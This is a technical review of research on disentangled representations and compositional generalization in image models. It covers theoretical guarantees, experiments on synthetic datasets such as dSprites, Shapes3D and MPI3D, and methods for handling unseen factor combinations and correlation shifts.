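- The functions are differentiable, and C is well behaved.
- Every state of each sprite that occurs in the test also occurs in training.
- The training pictures vary enough to reveal each sprite completely. If one sprite can hide another, every pixel of the hidden one must be visible in at least one picture.
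- The learned renderings agree with the true ones at some starting point, because otherwise a constant could move from one canvas to the other.

In the experiments, one sprite varied freely in each training picture while the other kept a base form. An ordinary network fitted these pictures well, with an R² of 0.948, but across all combinations its R² fell to −0.500, which is worse than always drawing the average picture. A model with the overlay step built in scored 0.957 on the training pictures and 0.951 across all combinations. Both models received the true factor values, a fully disentangled input, so the difference came from how the models combined those values.

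Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) saw a similar failure in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*. They trained image decoders to draw one blurred spot at a position given by separate x and y coordinates, but left out positions in the middle. At the omitted positions, the decoders drew several spots, roughly a blend of training images with the right x and others with the right y. Adding images was the wrong way to combine the coordinates, because a round spot of this kind is the product of a vertical stripe and a horizontal one.

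*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for compositional generalization that applies to any network, even if C is unknown. According to the paper, the assumptions of Wiedemer and colleagues typically imply this condition when the data have such a structure.

A model that recognises images has the further problem that it isn't given the factor values. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) studies autoencoders, the family of models that includes the VAE. The representation is object-centric, meaning each object gets its own part of the list, called a slot.

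The theorem assumes that each pixel depends on at most one object at a time, which semi-transparent objects would violate, and that the pixels of an object share information. The training images must show every state of each object, though not every combination, and the corresponding slot values must form a convex set, one without gaps or dents. If the decoder renders one image per slot and adds these images together, it also renders new combinations correctly.

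That still leaves the encoder, which has never received an image of a new combination and may scramble it. The authors add a training step that recombines slots from different training images, decodes the result into a new image, and encodes that image again. The loss penalises any difference between the slots that went in and those that came out:

‖ĝ(f̂(z′)) − z′‖²,

where ĝ is the encoder, f̂ the decoder and z′ the recombined slots. An autoencoder that also drives this loss to its minimum provably recovers the right slots for every combination. In effect, the decoder supplies the missing training images, and it can do so only because it already generalises.

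### Classifiers whose scores add up

Additive structure can also be in a classifier's scores. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, study images with several labelled attributes. They assume that the probability of an image x, given attributes z₁ to z_m, has the form

p(x | z) ∝ exp(−E₁(x, z₁) − … − E_m(x, z_m)).

Each energy E measures how badly the image fits one attribute, and the total energy is their sum. This allows many different images to have the same attributes, whereas a deterministic drawing program produces only one image for each set of attributes.

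The running example is Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land. If the training data contains no waterbirds on land, their total energy can still be computed because energies add. It equals the total for landbirds on land, minus landbirds on water, plus waterbirds on water. More generally, the method generalizes to every combination that can be written as a weighted sum of training combinations, with weights that sum to 1 and may be negative. This set is called the discrete affine hull, and provably no guarantee extends beyond it.

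The hull of the red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts from the opening example contains only those three combinations. When color and shape are perfectly correlated in training, as they are here, additivity does not help with a red heart.

The hull grows quickly as the training data becomes more varied. For m attributes with d values each, the hull of 2c(md + d log d) randomly drawn combinations contains every possible combination with probability above 1 − 1/c. The theorem is stated for large d, but as a rough illustration, six attributes with ten values each and c = 10 give about 1,700 draws out of a million possible combinations.

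When a group is missing from the training data, an ordinary classifier learns that the group has probability zero, which is true of that data. Compositional risk minimization first trains a classifier with additive scores, then replaces the groups' training frequencies with equal ones and computes the missing group's offset from the training images. Mahajan and colleagues removed one group at a time from Waterbirds and measured accuracy on the worst-performing group in the full test set. Ordinary training averaged 43.0%, compositional risk minimization 78.7% and the best rival 75.5%. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, ordinary training averaged 39.0%, compositional risk minimization 81.8% and the best rival 67.8%.

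The method requires attribute labels but not a disentangled encoder. The experiments used ordinary pretrained networks with a linear layer on top.

### Disentangled inputs that still fail

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, start with an ideal representation and work out what a common kind of learner does with it. In this representation, the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a red heart is as similar to a red square as to a blue heart. The learner passes each input through a network with fixed random weights and uses gradient descent to train a linear readout on the network's output. This is a kernel model, whose predictions depend on the inputs only through their similarities, and it approximates some very wide neural networks.

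Such a model can fit any training data. For two components, its prediction on a training input is f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂), where the last term is specific to the pair. A pair absent from training has no such term, so the prediction is f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂). With more components, the prediction also includes terms for any partial combinations that appeared in training.

The model therefore cannot solve some tasks. Suppose A, B and C belong to one group, D, E and F belong to another, and the task is to judge whether two items belong together. Among the pairs missing from training are A with C and D with F, which belong together, and A with F and D with C, which don't. The scores of the two matching pairs add up to the same total as the scores of the two mismatched pairs, because both sums contain the same four terms, so the model cannot score both matching pairs above both mismatched ones.

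Additive tasks can go wrong as well. One failure is the memorization leak, in which the readout puts some weight on pair-specific features that are useless for new pairs. The authors analyse a task in which each component has a hidden number and the answer is the sum. If training includes every pair in which at least one component belongs to a chosen set of p values, the prediction for a new pair is the true sum multiplied by

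m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

S measures how strongly the representation encodes each single component, and equals 0.5 when there are no pair-specific features. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 0.67, so the model answers 4.7 when the correct sum is 7. With three chosen values, m rises to 0.86. Depth can make the leak worse. In random networks with a common type of unit, the representation becomes entirely pair-specific as depth goes to infinity, and the model becomes a lookup table.

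The other failure is shortcut bias. In one task, a context cue determines which of two features gives the answer. In the hardest version, the training data leave out so many feature combinations that the context alone predicts two-thirds of the training answers. Depending on its depth and type of unit, a network gets either all the new combinations right or all of them wrong. When the training data leave out fewer combinations, a much wider range of networks succeeds.

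Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same patterns in fully trained convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers on tasks made from images of digits and objects. The networks predicted sums that were too small, and their accuracy on the hardest context task was below chance. The theory covers only kernel models, so its limits may not apply to networks that learn new features.

In the rectangle, moving the red heart from (1, 1) to (0.3, 1) adds (−0.7, 0) to its embedding, a displacement specific to the pair of red and heart. Linear factorization rules out such displacements, and without them the leak in the kernel theory disappears.

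### What each guarantee asks for

| Result | Encoder | Readout or decoder | Training coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uselis and colleagues | Fixed, with additive embeddings and perpendicular shifts | Linear, with the widest margin | Just over half of all combinations, or k + 1 chosen ones |
| Wiedemer and colleagues, sprites | None, since the model receives the factor values | Combines parts by the true, known rule | Every state of each part, with enough variety to reveal it |
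| Wiedemer and colleagues, object slots | Inverts the decoder on recombined slots too | Adds one image per slot | Every state of each object, in a convex set |
| Mahajan and colleagues | Any that lets the classifier fit the training groups perfectly | Adds scores across attributes and adjusts for missing groups | Combinations whose affine hull contains the new ones |
| Lachapelle and colleagues | Learned, and disentangled as a result | Linear and as sparse as each task | All possible images and infinitely many tasks |

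The guarantees in the table require the model to combine parts the way the data do, except for the theorem of Lachapelle and colleagues, which makes no claim about new combinations. Separate components in the input are not enough to meet this requirement, and they are unnecessary where additivity holds in the embeddings or the scores.

The guarantees differ most in how they treat the encoder. Only the theorem on object slots includes a way to train it for combinations missing from the data. Uselis and colleagues assume that the red heart's embedding is already at the fourth corner, and Mahajan and colleagues assume exact scores for every possible image, including those that are very rare in training. A real encoder never trained on a red heart could place it anywhere, and only experiments can show how close it lands to the corner.

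## Controlled experiments: unseen factor values and broken correlations

Since 2020, several groups have tested how trained encoders handle unfamiliar images. They used datasets in which they controlled every factor, so they could leave chosen values of a factor out of training, or correlate two factors in training and remove the correlation in the test.

### A robot finger and a coloured cube

Dittadi and colleagues used a three-jointed robot finger that reaches into a bowl-shaped arena containing a cube. Seven factors describe each scene: the three joint angles, the cube's position along two axes, its rotation and its hue. They rendered a million images, less than 0.1% of the roughly 1.5 billion possible scenes, and took 1,809 labelled photographs of the real apparatus. The factors are not fully independent, because the finger cannot pass through the cube or the floor.

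They trained 1,080 VAEs, ten for each of 108 configurations. They trained half on single images and half on pairs of images that differed in one factor. Only training on pairs produced properly disentangled models, and 29% of the models trained this way had a DCI score above 0.99.

Each encoder was trained on images showing eight of the twelve cube colours, then frozen. Two types of readout, boosted trees and a small neural network, were trained on 10,000 images to predict the six factors other than colour. Error was measured as the mean absolute error, with each factor rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

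In the OOD1 tests, the encoder had been trained on the test colours but the readout had not. In one version, the readout was trained only on red cubes and tested on the other seven colours. In two others, it was trained on four colours and tested on the other four. The two groups of colours were at opposite ends of the hue scale in one of these versions and alternated along it in the other. In the OOD2 tests, the readout was trained on all eight colours, and the test images showed either four further colours absent from the encoder's training data or the real apparatus.

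In OOD1, more disentangled encoders gave lower errors. The relationship was strong for trees and mild for neural readouts, as expected if trees depend on the representation's axes and neural networks can undo a mixture. However, Dittadi (2023), in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, reports that partial disentanglement made little difference to neural readouts. Their error varied widely unless the encoder was fully disentangled, in which case it was reliably low. This is possibly because, when the answer depends on one component, training easily finds the solution that ignores the others, including the one that encodes the new colour.

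In OOD2, the relationship was weak for new colours and minor at best for photographs. The thesis shows that when the cube had a new colour, the encoder very often got its rotation wrong, no matter how well it had separated rotation from colour on familiar colours. The VAE then redrew the cube in one of its training colours.

A much simpler method, adding random noise to the encoders' training images, clearly lowered the errors in OOD2 but had no effect in OOD1. Half of the encoders had trained with this noise, which included smooth grey patches meant to resemble uneven lighting. On the photographs, readouts on these encoders located the cube to within 5% of its range on each axis, on average. Dittadi and colleagues later trained robot-control policies on some of the same encoders and found that disentanglement played a negligible role, even with familiar colours.

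### Predicting the unseen value itself

The cube's colour was new, but no readout had to predict it. Schott and colleagues set a harder task, in which the model must predict the very factor that has left its training range. They trained more than 2,000 models with 17 methods on four datasets:

- dSprites, which consists of flat white shapes
- Shapes3D
- MPI3D, which consists of photographs of objects on a robot arm
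- CelebGlow, a new set of generated faces that vary in smile, hair colour and age

Four of the methods are designed for disentanglement and use a frozen encoder with a neural readout. The other 13 are ordinary supervised networks, three of them pretrained on large photo collections.

Each training set contained roughly 30% of the images. For extrapolation, the researchers removed the upper end of every factor with a natural order, and for interpolation they removed values at regular intervals. They also tested new combinations of familiar values, as Montero and colleagues had done. The score is R², which is negative for anything worse than always guessing the average. These are the average scores of seven of the methods on the MPI3D photographs:

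| Method | Random split | Values between those in training | Values beyond those in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, single images | 0.794 | 0.109 | −0.099 |
| Ada-GVAE, image pairs | 0.645 | 0.095 | −0.036 |
| SlowVAE, image pairs | 0.890 | −0.109 | −0.315 |
| PCL, image pairs | 0.958 | 0.218 | −0.041 |
| Plain convolutional network, supervised | 0.998 | 0.263 | 0.183 |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 1.000 | 0.294 | 0.220 |
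| ResNet-50, pretrained, then supervised | 0.998 | 0.436 | 0.541 |

All of the methods did far worse on unseen values, and the disentanglement methods did worst at extrapolation. The ranking varied by dataset, though. On dSprites, SlowVAE extrapolated better than the other 16 methods (0.667), and PCL was the best at interpolation (0.864). Pretraining more than doubled ResNet-50's extrapolation score on MPI3D but lowered it on Shapes3D, from 0.628 to 0.461. These networks are small by 2026 standards, so the results are weak evidence about how the largest current vision models would do.

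The errors had a pattern. For each extrapolated value, Schott and colleagues computed

r = |prediction − training mean| / |true value − training mean|.

If the training positions average 0.4 and the object is at 0.9, a prediction of 0.6 gives r = (0.6 − 0.4)/(0.9 − 0.4) = 0.4. Among the supervised and pretrained networks, r was mostly between 0 and 1, so the predictions were too close to the training mean. Different architectures also made similar mistakes. On three of the four datasets, their predictions for extrapolated values correlated with each other at 0.57 or more, and with the truth at −0.48 or less.

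When only one factor left its training range, however, predictions of the other factors stayed close to their usual accuracy, although they varied more from model to model. A supervised network with no disentanglement objective can therefore still predict position about as well as usual when the size is unfamiliar.

### Why the oracle succeeded

Among the four disentanglement methods, encoders with higher DCI scores tended to have more accurate readouts (Pearson correlation of 0.63), though the strength of this relationship varied by dataset and type of shift. Yet as a group, these methods performed worse than the supervised networks. Schott and colleagues also trained the same kind of readout on the true factor values (an oracle representation), and it reached an R² of at least 0.99 on every split, including extrapolation.

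These results are compatible because the correlation is only among encoders trained without factor labels. A supervised network uses the labels to learn its features, whereas a β-VAE may have discarded some of the necessary detail before the readout is trained. The β-VAE's score of 0.794 on familiar photographs suggests that it did. Lost detail can't be the only cause of poor extrapolation, because PCL reached 0.958 on familiar photographs and still failed to extrapolate.

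The oracle has no encoder. Its readout receives the correct value for every test image, including values beyond the training range, and only has to copy it. The experiment therefore shows that the readout was not the bottleneck, and that disentanglement would be enough if it persisted under the shift, which it evidently did not in the trained encoders. The robot study suggests the same, since disentanglement helped when the encoder's inputs were familiar and mostly stopped helping when they were not. Schott and colleagues compare their own tests to OOD2.

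The oracle is also easier to read factors from than some representations with a perfect DCI score. The researchers tried the true values and the true values with their signs flipped, but an encoder can stretch a factor and still count as disentangled. Suppose a component equals the square of the position, and training covers positions from 0 to 1. The readout then has to learn a square root. A piecewise-linear network would continue past the training range with a slope of about 0.5. For an object at 1.5, where the component is 2.25, it would predict about 1 + 0.5 × 1.25 = 1.625.

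Boosted trees cannot extrapolate even when given the oracle's values, so disentanglement would not help them extrapolate. They gained the most from disentanglement in the robot study, where the answers stayed within the training range.

### Why the correlations do not establish a cause

"More disentangled encoders transferred better" is a statement about separately trained models, and those models differed in other ways too.

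In the robot study, nearly all the highly disentangled encoders had trained on image pairs. Among these, encoders with higher DCI scores also reconstructed the images more accurately. According to Dittadi, this is probably because the encoders that fell short of full disentanglement had typically dropped the cube's rotation, since the training penalty was too strong and rotation affects few pixels. Cube rotation is one of the six factors in the transfer error, so an encoder that drops it will have a higher error with any colour. The missing factor can also lower the DCI score. Some of the correlation between DCI score and transfer error may therefore reflect lost information rather than how the encoder arranged the rest.

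Dittadi and colleagues correlated disentanglement with the error on new colours, not with the increase in error from familiar colours to new ones. DCI scores also correlated strongly with the accuracy of decision-tree models on familiar images. An encoder that is better on all images would produce the same pattern, so the choice of score makes this explanation harder to rule out.

Schott and colleagues computed their DCI scores on test images as well as training images. An encoder that mixes up its components on unseen factor values therefore gets a lower DCI score and also performs worse. This makes 0.63 weak evidence about whether a DCI score computed only on training images could predict performance.

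The oracle experiment is closer to an intervention than the correlations are, but it changes the encoder's errors as well as its axes. A cleaner experiment would mix one encoder's components with a rotation and train the same readout on the original and mixed versions, so that only the alignment of the axes differs. By the earlier argument about rotations, an L2-penalised linear readout should perform the same on both, while trees should do worse on the mixed version.

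### When training ties two factors together

In the tests so far, the training data lacked certain values. In tests of broken correlations, the training data contain all the values, but two factors vary together. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* uses 4,260 models to examine what encoders learn from such data.

With independent factors, a VAE merely has no reason to prefer the true ones over a mixture. With correlated factors, the training objective favours the mixture. Suppose size s and position p are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.8. The pair (s, p) cannot match the VAE's target of independent standard normals, but the sum and the difference can. The variance of s + p is 1 + 1 + 1.6 = 3.6, the variance of s − p is 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4, and their covariance is 1 − 1 = 0. After rescaling,

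(s + p)/√3.6 and (s − p)/√0.4

match the target distribution exactly.

Träuble and colleagues prove a general version. If a model's components are independent by design, the factors are not, and a smooth, invertible map connects the two, then the model can match the data perfectly only if it is entangled. A disentangled model would assign probability to combinations of factor values that never occur. In the robot study, for example, varying one component at a time in the most disentangled VAEs produced images of the finger passing through the cube.

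The researchers correlated one pair of factors and left the rest independent. In one version of Shapes3D, object size and viewing angle were correlated with a scatter of 20% of their range. The trained models typically had one component for the main direction of the correlation and another for the direction across it, like the sum and difference above. A pairwise entanglement score averaged 0.38 for size and angle, against a median of 0.09 for the other pairs. When the scatter was 70%, the score for size and angle fell to 0.13. The effect was much smaller on the other datasets, for instance 0.20 against 0.16 on MPI3D.

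The researchers took the model with the best DCI score from the most strongly correlated version of Shapes3D. It had merged size and viewing angle but separated everything else. More surprisingly, when they broke the correlation by giving it large objects at small viewing angles, a combination with zero probability in training, it reconstructed them. On a plot of the two merged components, the training images formed a slanted grid, and the new images fell roughly where the grid would be if it continued in a straight line. The researchers examined only a few models this closely, and reconstruction is not the same as prediction. Still, the entangled encoder responded in an orderly way to unseen combinations, which the theorem on linear readouts allows.

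Labels can partly undo the mixing. With 100 labelled images, a linear regression from the two merged components to the two true factors lowered the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. The regression fails for factors without a natural order, such as categories. Training on image pairs that differ in one factor worked better and often gave perfect DCI scores, even when the two factors were correlated in the pairs.

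### Independence within groups

A model trained with labels for every factor can still become less accurate when the correlation between factors changes. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two quantities, s₁ and s₂, which have a correlation of 0.8 in training, and a noisy measurement of each, x₁ and x₂. The best linear estimate of s₁ is 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂, which includes x₂ because s₂ is correlated with s₁. This estimate and its counterpart for s₂ explain 91.9% of the variance in the training distribution but only 87.6% once the correlation disappears.

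The usual remedy in disentanglement research is to force the two parts of the representation, z₁ and z₂, to be independent, but this loses information when the factors are correlated. If z₁ contained everything about s₁ and z₂ everything about s₂, the two parts would also be correlated, so making them independent removes information from at least one of them. In the example, the variance explained drops to 69.8% in training and 65.0% in the test.

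Funke and colleagues ask for independence only among cases that share a value of one factor:

I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = 0 and I(z₁; z₂ | s₂) = 0,

where I is the mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero only for independent variables. If the factors are sex and smiling, then among smiling faces the part for smiling should reveal nothing about the part for sex. The correlation between the factors themselves may remain. In the linear example, each estimate then uses only its own measurement and explains 90.9% of the variance with or without the correlation. That costs one percentage point on familiar data and gains 3.3 after the shift.

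For images, the method takes the training images in a batch that share a label, such as smiling faces, and randomly shuffles the other parts of their representations among them. A discriminator network learns to tell the shuffled representations from the original ones, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. If the discriminator does no better than chance, the parts are independent within that group.

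The researchers tested this on CelebA photographs, which they selected so that most men smiled and most women did not, with a correlation of 0.8. These are the error rates for each group:

| Training objective | Non-smiling women (common) | Smiling men (common) | Smiling women (rare) | Non-smiling men (rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 4% | 5% | 33% | 49% |
| Labels and independence | 24% | 28% | 11% | 26% |
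| Labels and independence within groups | 9% | 9% | 19% | 25% |

With equal weight on the four groups, the average errors are about 23%, 22% and 16%. But if the correlation is 0.8 and both attributes are evenly split, 90% of the faces are in the common groups, and training on labels alone gives about 8% errors, compared with about 10% for independence within groups. Enforcing independence within groups therefore helps only someone who expects the correlation to change or cares about the rare groups.

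This is better evidence of a cause than the correlations across models, because only the training objective changes while the data, labels and type of encoder stay the same. But it supports only one specific kind of separation. Plain independence hardly changed the average error in the table, although in separate runs with one component per attribute it raised the DCI score on uncorrelated faces from 0.46 to 0.60. Independence within groups raised that score to 0.81.

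The method also requires someone to name the attributes, label at least some of the images, and decide which correlations the model should not use. The shuffling works only for attributes with discrete values. The encoder was a small three-layer network. The training set still contained some smiling women and non-smiling men, so the result does not extend to combinations that are missing altogether.

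Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *C-Disentanglement*, instead group images by a label for the suspected common cause of the correlation. In a set of fruit pictures, the type of fruit explains why red goes with round, so their VAE keeps its components independent within each type. They trained it on Shapes3D with colour tied to shape in some of the images, for instance by making red objects cubes, and tested it on images in which all factors varied independently. Their method classified shapes more accurately than two other methods and lost less accuracy from training to test. The other methods did not use the grouping labels, so the extra information may explain part of the gain. On CelebA, their method had a DCI score of 0.12, compared with 0.17 for a standard method that encourages overall independence. Liu and colleagues expected this because they consider the score valid only when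 the factors are uncorrelated.

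## Controlled experiments: unseen combinations of familiar factors

New combinations should be the easiest shift for a disentangled model, because only the pairing of familiar factor values is new. In one encouraging early result from 2018, a model called SCAN generated an image of a room with a white suitcase, blue walls and a magenta floor, although its training images never showed those three together. Later experiments suggest that such successes depended on which combinations were missing from training, and how many.

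### From one missing combination to a missing range

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, trained VAEs on dSprites, the set of flat white shapes, and left out more and more of it:

- **One combination of all five factors.** They split each factor into three bins, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and removed one: small ellipses in the bottom right corner, rotated by 120 to 240 degrees.
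- **A range of combinations.** They removed every square in the right half of the picture, whatever its size, angle or height. Squares on the left and other shapes on the right stayed in.
- **Extrapolation.** They removed everything in the right half.

The first test removes one bin in 243, while the second removes about a sixth of all images. More importantly, an ellipse missing from training in the first test still has close neighbours there, such as the same ellipse turned slightly less. A model can get it roughly right by blending similar images, without separating shape from position. In the second test, a square at the far right has no such neighbour. The nearest training squares are half a picture away, and every training image with an object in that spot shows some other shape.

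All the models could redraw the missing ellipses, whatever their disentanglement score, and the entangled ones tended to be more accurate. All of them failed the other two tests. When asked for a square on the right, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled models drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training.

Since none of these VAEs was perfectly disentangled, the researchers also removed the encoder and trained a decoder directly on the true factor values. Its overall error was lower, but it still could not draw the missing squares. They then tried a task that forces a model to use the factors separately: take one image and change a single property, such as shape, to match a second image. Lower errors are better in the results:

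| Left out of training | Disentanglement score | Error on training images | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combination | 0.96 | 36.57 | 13.74 |
| A range of combinations | 0.71 | 50.10 | 346.10 |
| Half of all positions | 0.82 | 31.73 | 19,138.82 |

Montero and colleagues suspect that earlier successes came from tests at the easy end of this scale. They could not tell exactly what SCAN's training set had excluded. In another case, a disentangled VAE redrew handwritten digits in a style missing from training, such as a thick 7, but nobody had checked whether an entangled VAE could do the same.

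### Where the encoder puts an unseen square

If a VAE reconstructs a right-hand square as an ellipse, the error is in either the encoder or the decoder. *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) examined the latent representation to find out which. It used the property-swapping task to get highly disentangled models, with alignment scores typically above 0.95. The combinations left out of training were right-hand squares in dSprites, blue and purple pill shapes in Shapes3D, and cylinders in raised positions in MPI3D.

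The models usually got the position or colour right and the shape wrong. Squares became ellipses, pills became spheres and cylinders became pyramids. Errors in shape were larger than errors in position, size or colour.

For each factor, the researchers then found the component that tracked it best and plotted where the images landed. Familiar combinations formed an orderly pattern. The unseen squares and pills shifted from the gap left for them towards places that familiar combinations already occupied. As with the red heart at (0.3, 1) instead of (1, 1), the theorem about linear readouts gives no guarantee here. The shift was milder on MPI3D, though the unseen images were more scattered.

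Two further experiments tested the encoder alone, and it failed in both. In one, the researchers dropped the decoder and trained the encoder with labels to output the true factor values. In the other, they trained a whole model on every image, froze its decoder, and trained a new encoder without the missing combinations. The frozen decoder could already draw a square on the right, so the failure had to come from the encoder.

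Changing the decoder did not help much either. Other researchers had credited the spatial broadcast decoder with success on new combinations. Montero and colleagues reproduced this success with pictures of a single circle. They left out pictures with the circle in the middle, and the encoder still placed those unseen circles correctly. But when the pictures could show a triangle or a square, and only squares were missing from the middle, the encoder misplaced the unseen squares.

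Models did generalize to unseen combinations of warm-coloured floors and cold-coloured walls in Shapes3D, and of shapes and background colours in MPI3D. In these cases the two factors control different pixels, so the encoder can read each factor from a different part of the image. Shape and position jointly determine the same pixels, so an encoder has to learn how they interact. SCAN's room may have been easy for the same reason as the Shapes3D and MPI3D cases, since its suitcase, walls and floor are separate surfaces.

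A model with discrete components also failed on the right-hand squares. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the failure occurs because shape is a category while the components are continuous. The interaction account fits the results better, although it is based on only a handful of factor pairs.

### Reading factors from a frozen encoder

Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, object that pixel error in redrawn images depends on the decoder and is a poor guide to whether the model got the shape right. They left out one combination of shape and size, trained an encoder on the remaining images, and trained a small neural network to predict the factors from the encoder's output. They repeated this for five to eight combinations per dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of their seven methods, adjusted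 so that guessing scores 0. "New" means the left-out combination, and "random" means a randomly drawn test set.

| Method | dSprites, new | dSprites, random | Shapes3D, new | Shapes3D, random | MPI3D, new | MPI3D, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.0 | 89.4 | 14.8 | 99.9 | 2.3 | 91.3 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.0 | 86.2 | 17.7 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 83.5 |
| FactorVAE | 0.9 | 77.1 | 6.4 | 98.1 | 0.0 | 88.6 |
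| PartedVAE, some labels | 0.0 | 48.5 | 30.3 | 88.9 | 0.0 | 60.6 |
| MTD, all labels | 0.0 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 95.4 |

The gap may be larger than it looks, because most of the random-split figures match the paper's averages over all factors, including hard ones such as rotation. For shape and size together, the β-VAE was right on more than 98% of random dSprites images.

These failures may not all come from the encoder. If small hearts are missing from training, a neural readout could learn that a small object is never a heart. Mahon and colleagues tried linear readouts, which could not learn such a rule as easily, but these mostly did worse. Their failure on new pairs is hard to interpret, though, because they were weak even on random dSprites images, where they averaged 46% with the β-VAE, against 89% for the neural readouts.

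The paper also argues that disentanglement does predict success when measured properly. Standard metrics can match two factors to the same component and miss information that appears only when two components are read together. The proposed alternative matches each factor to a different component and measures how well that component alone predicts the factor. This score correlated at 0.85 with accuracy on new pairs, compared with 0.46 for the disentanglement part of DCI.

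That correlation is fragile. It is based on 18 points (six methods on three datasets), and accuracy was close to zero on two of the datasets. On Shapes3D alone the correlation is also 0.85, but it falls to about 0.44 when recalculated from the paper's figures without PartedVAE, which was trained with some labels. PartedVAE had more information than most of the other methods, so its lead may not be due to disentanglement.

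Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, came to the opposite conclusion. They trained encoders on a random tenth of dSprites or MPI3D, trained linear readouts on as few as 100 labelled images, and tested on the rest. Raising β, the strength of the β-VAE's penalty, generally made the readouts worse on new combinations, and no penalty usually worked best. None of four disentanglement metrics, including DCI, correlated positively with performance on dSprites.

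A larger β also forces the encoder to discard more of the image, so any benefit of better-separated components is confounded with the harm from lost detail. Layers just before or after the ten-number bottleneck often worked better than the bottleneck itself, which suggests that the format or the amount of information mattered. The test is also closer to the easy end of Montero's tests than the 90% figure suggests. Each test image is a new combination of all the factors, but because the split is random, the training set still includes squares on both sides of the picture.

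Xu and colleagues had more success with a different kind of structure, a short message made of discrete symbols. In their emergent-language models, the encoder converts an image into such a message and the decoder reconstructs the image from it. Features taken after the decoder had processed the message gave the best results when labels were scarce. However, success was only weakly related to how similar the messages for similar images were, a common measure of how language-like messages are.

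*Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (2023) likewise found that a β-VAE did worse than an ordinary baseline on new combinations, even though varying its components one at a time seemed to reveal some of the factors.

### One vector for each factor

The models so far mostly gave each factor a single number. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Vector-based Representation is the Key*, argue that this was the problem. They converted three methods to use a vector for each factor, converted a fourth the other way, and tested all of them much as Xu and colleagues had, with a random tenth of the images for training and 500 labels. The results on Shapes3D, where R² measures how well a linear readout predicts ordered factors in new combinations, were:

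| Method | R², single numbers | R², vectors | DCI, single numbers | DCI, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| SAE | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| VCT | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

R² also rose for all four methods on MPI3D. This is the best evidence in this group of studies that models trained for disentanglement can handle new combinations. It is weaker evidence that disentanglement is the reason, because β-TCVAE's DCI score fell by half while its R² nearly doubled.

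Longer vectors can also hold more information. Copying each number several times did not change the results, which rules out an effect of length alone but not of added information, since copies add none. A plain autoencoder, with no disentanglement objective, also improved with the same increases in size. At a given size, the disentanglement methods were better than the autoencoder at predicting ordered factors and worse at predicting categories.

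In a side experiment, Yang and colleagues separated disentanglement from generalization more cleanly by altering the true factor values in two ways. Mixing them with a random invertible matrix lowered the DCI score to 0.18, but the linear readouts still reached an R² of 0.99 and 100% accuracy on new combinations. Applying one scale and offset to the training values and different ones to the test values left DCI at 0.99, but R² fell to 0.46 and accuracy to 75%. These readouts depended more on the representation keeping the same meaning from training to test than on each factor having its own component.

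No independent replication of the main result appears to have been published. However, Liang and colleagues tested vectors for each factor in a different setting, a decoder trained without a whole block of combinations, and the vectors did not help.

### A decoder with perfect coordinates

As described earlier, the decoders that Liang and colleagues trained drew several blurred spots when they should have drawn one at a position left out of training. The study traced how this happens and tested remedies, using images of 28 × 28 pixels. Training left out a square block of positions in the centre, or in some runs a corner, but included every x and every y. The decoders received the two coordinates through separate inputs, with no encoder, so the representation was perfectly disentangled by design.

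Whether each coordinate was a single number or a vector of 28 numbers made little difference to the failure, although some formats let the network draw spots that overlapped the edge of the block.

To test whether the extra spots came from memorized training images, the researchers compared the network's output with two blends of what it had learned. They produced one by giving the network the correct x and the average of all the training inputs for y, and the other by giving it the correct y and the average of all the training inputs for x. The sum of the two blends roughly reproduced the faulty image.

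The researchers also traced how the coordinates mixed inside the network. At each layer, suppose a small step in x changes the activations by the vector a, and a small step in y changes them by b. Their score is

F = 1 − |a·b| / (‖a‖² + ‖b‖²).

F is 1 when the two changes are at right angles and 0.5 when they are identical. Both F and the accuracy of linear readouts for x and y declined gradually from layer to layer. The later layers therefore lost the separation present in the input, and the representation became badly distorted around the missing block.

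It is less certain that this mixing causes the failure. In another experiment, the researchers trained a network to draw one handwritten 4 at different angles, but left out angles between 160 and 200 degrees. For those angles, the network drew a faded overlay of the two nearest training images, even though its internal representation stayed smooth. Networks can evidently overlay remembered images even when their internal representation isn't distorted.

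### Two repairs

One repair changes the architecture so that each value of x and each value of y has its own 28 × 28 grid of learned numbers, 56 grids in all, which later layers turn into the picture. Two penalties keep the grids simple. The first pushes each grid towards being the product of one pattern across the columns and one down the rows, as a plain stripe is. The second discourages those patterns from singling out individual rows or columns.

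With the grids but neither penalty, the network had the lowest error on training positions and the highest on the missing ones. The first penalty alone reduced the error on missing positions slightly. The second alone reduced it a lot but somewhat raised the error on training positions. With both penalties, the error on missing positions was lowest and the training error stayed low. The method also worked when the missing block was in a corner.

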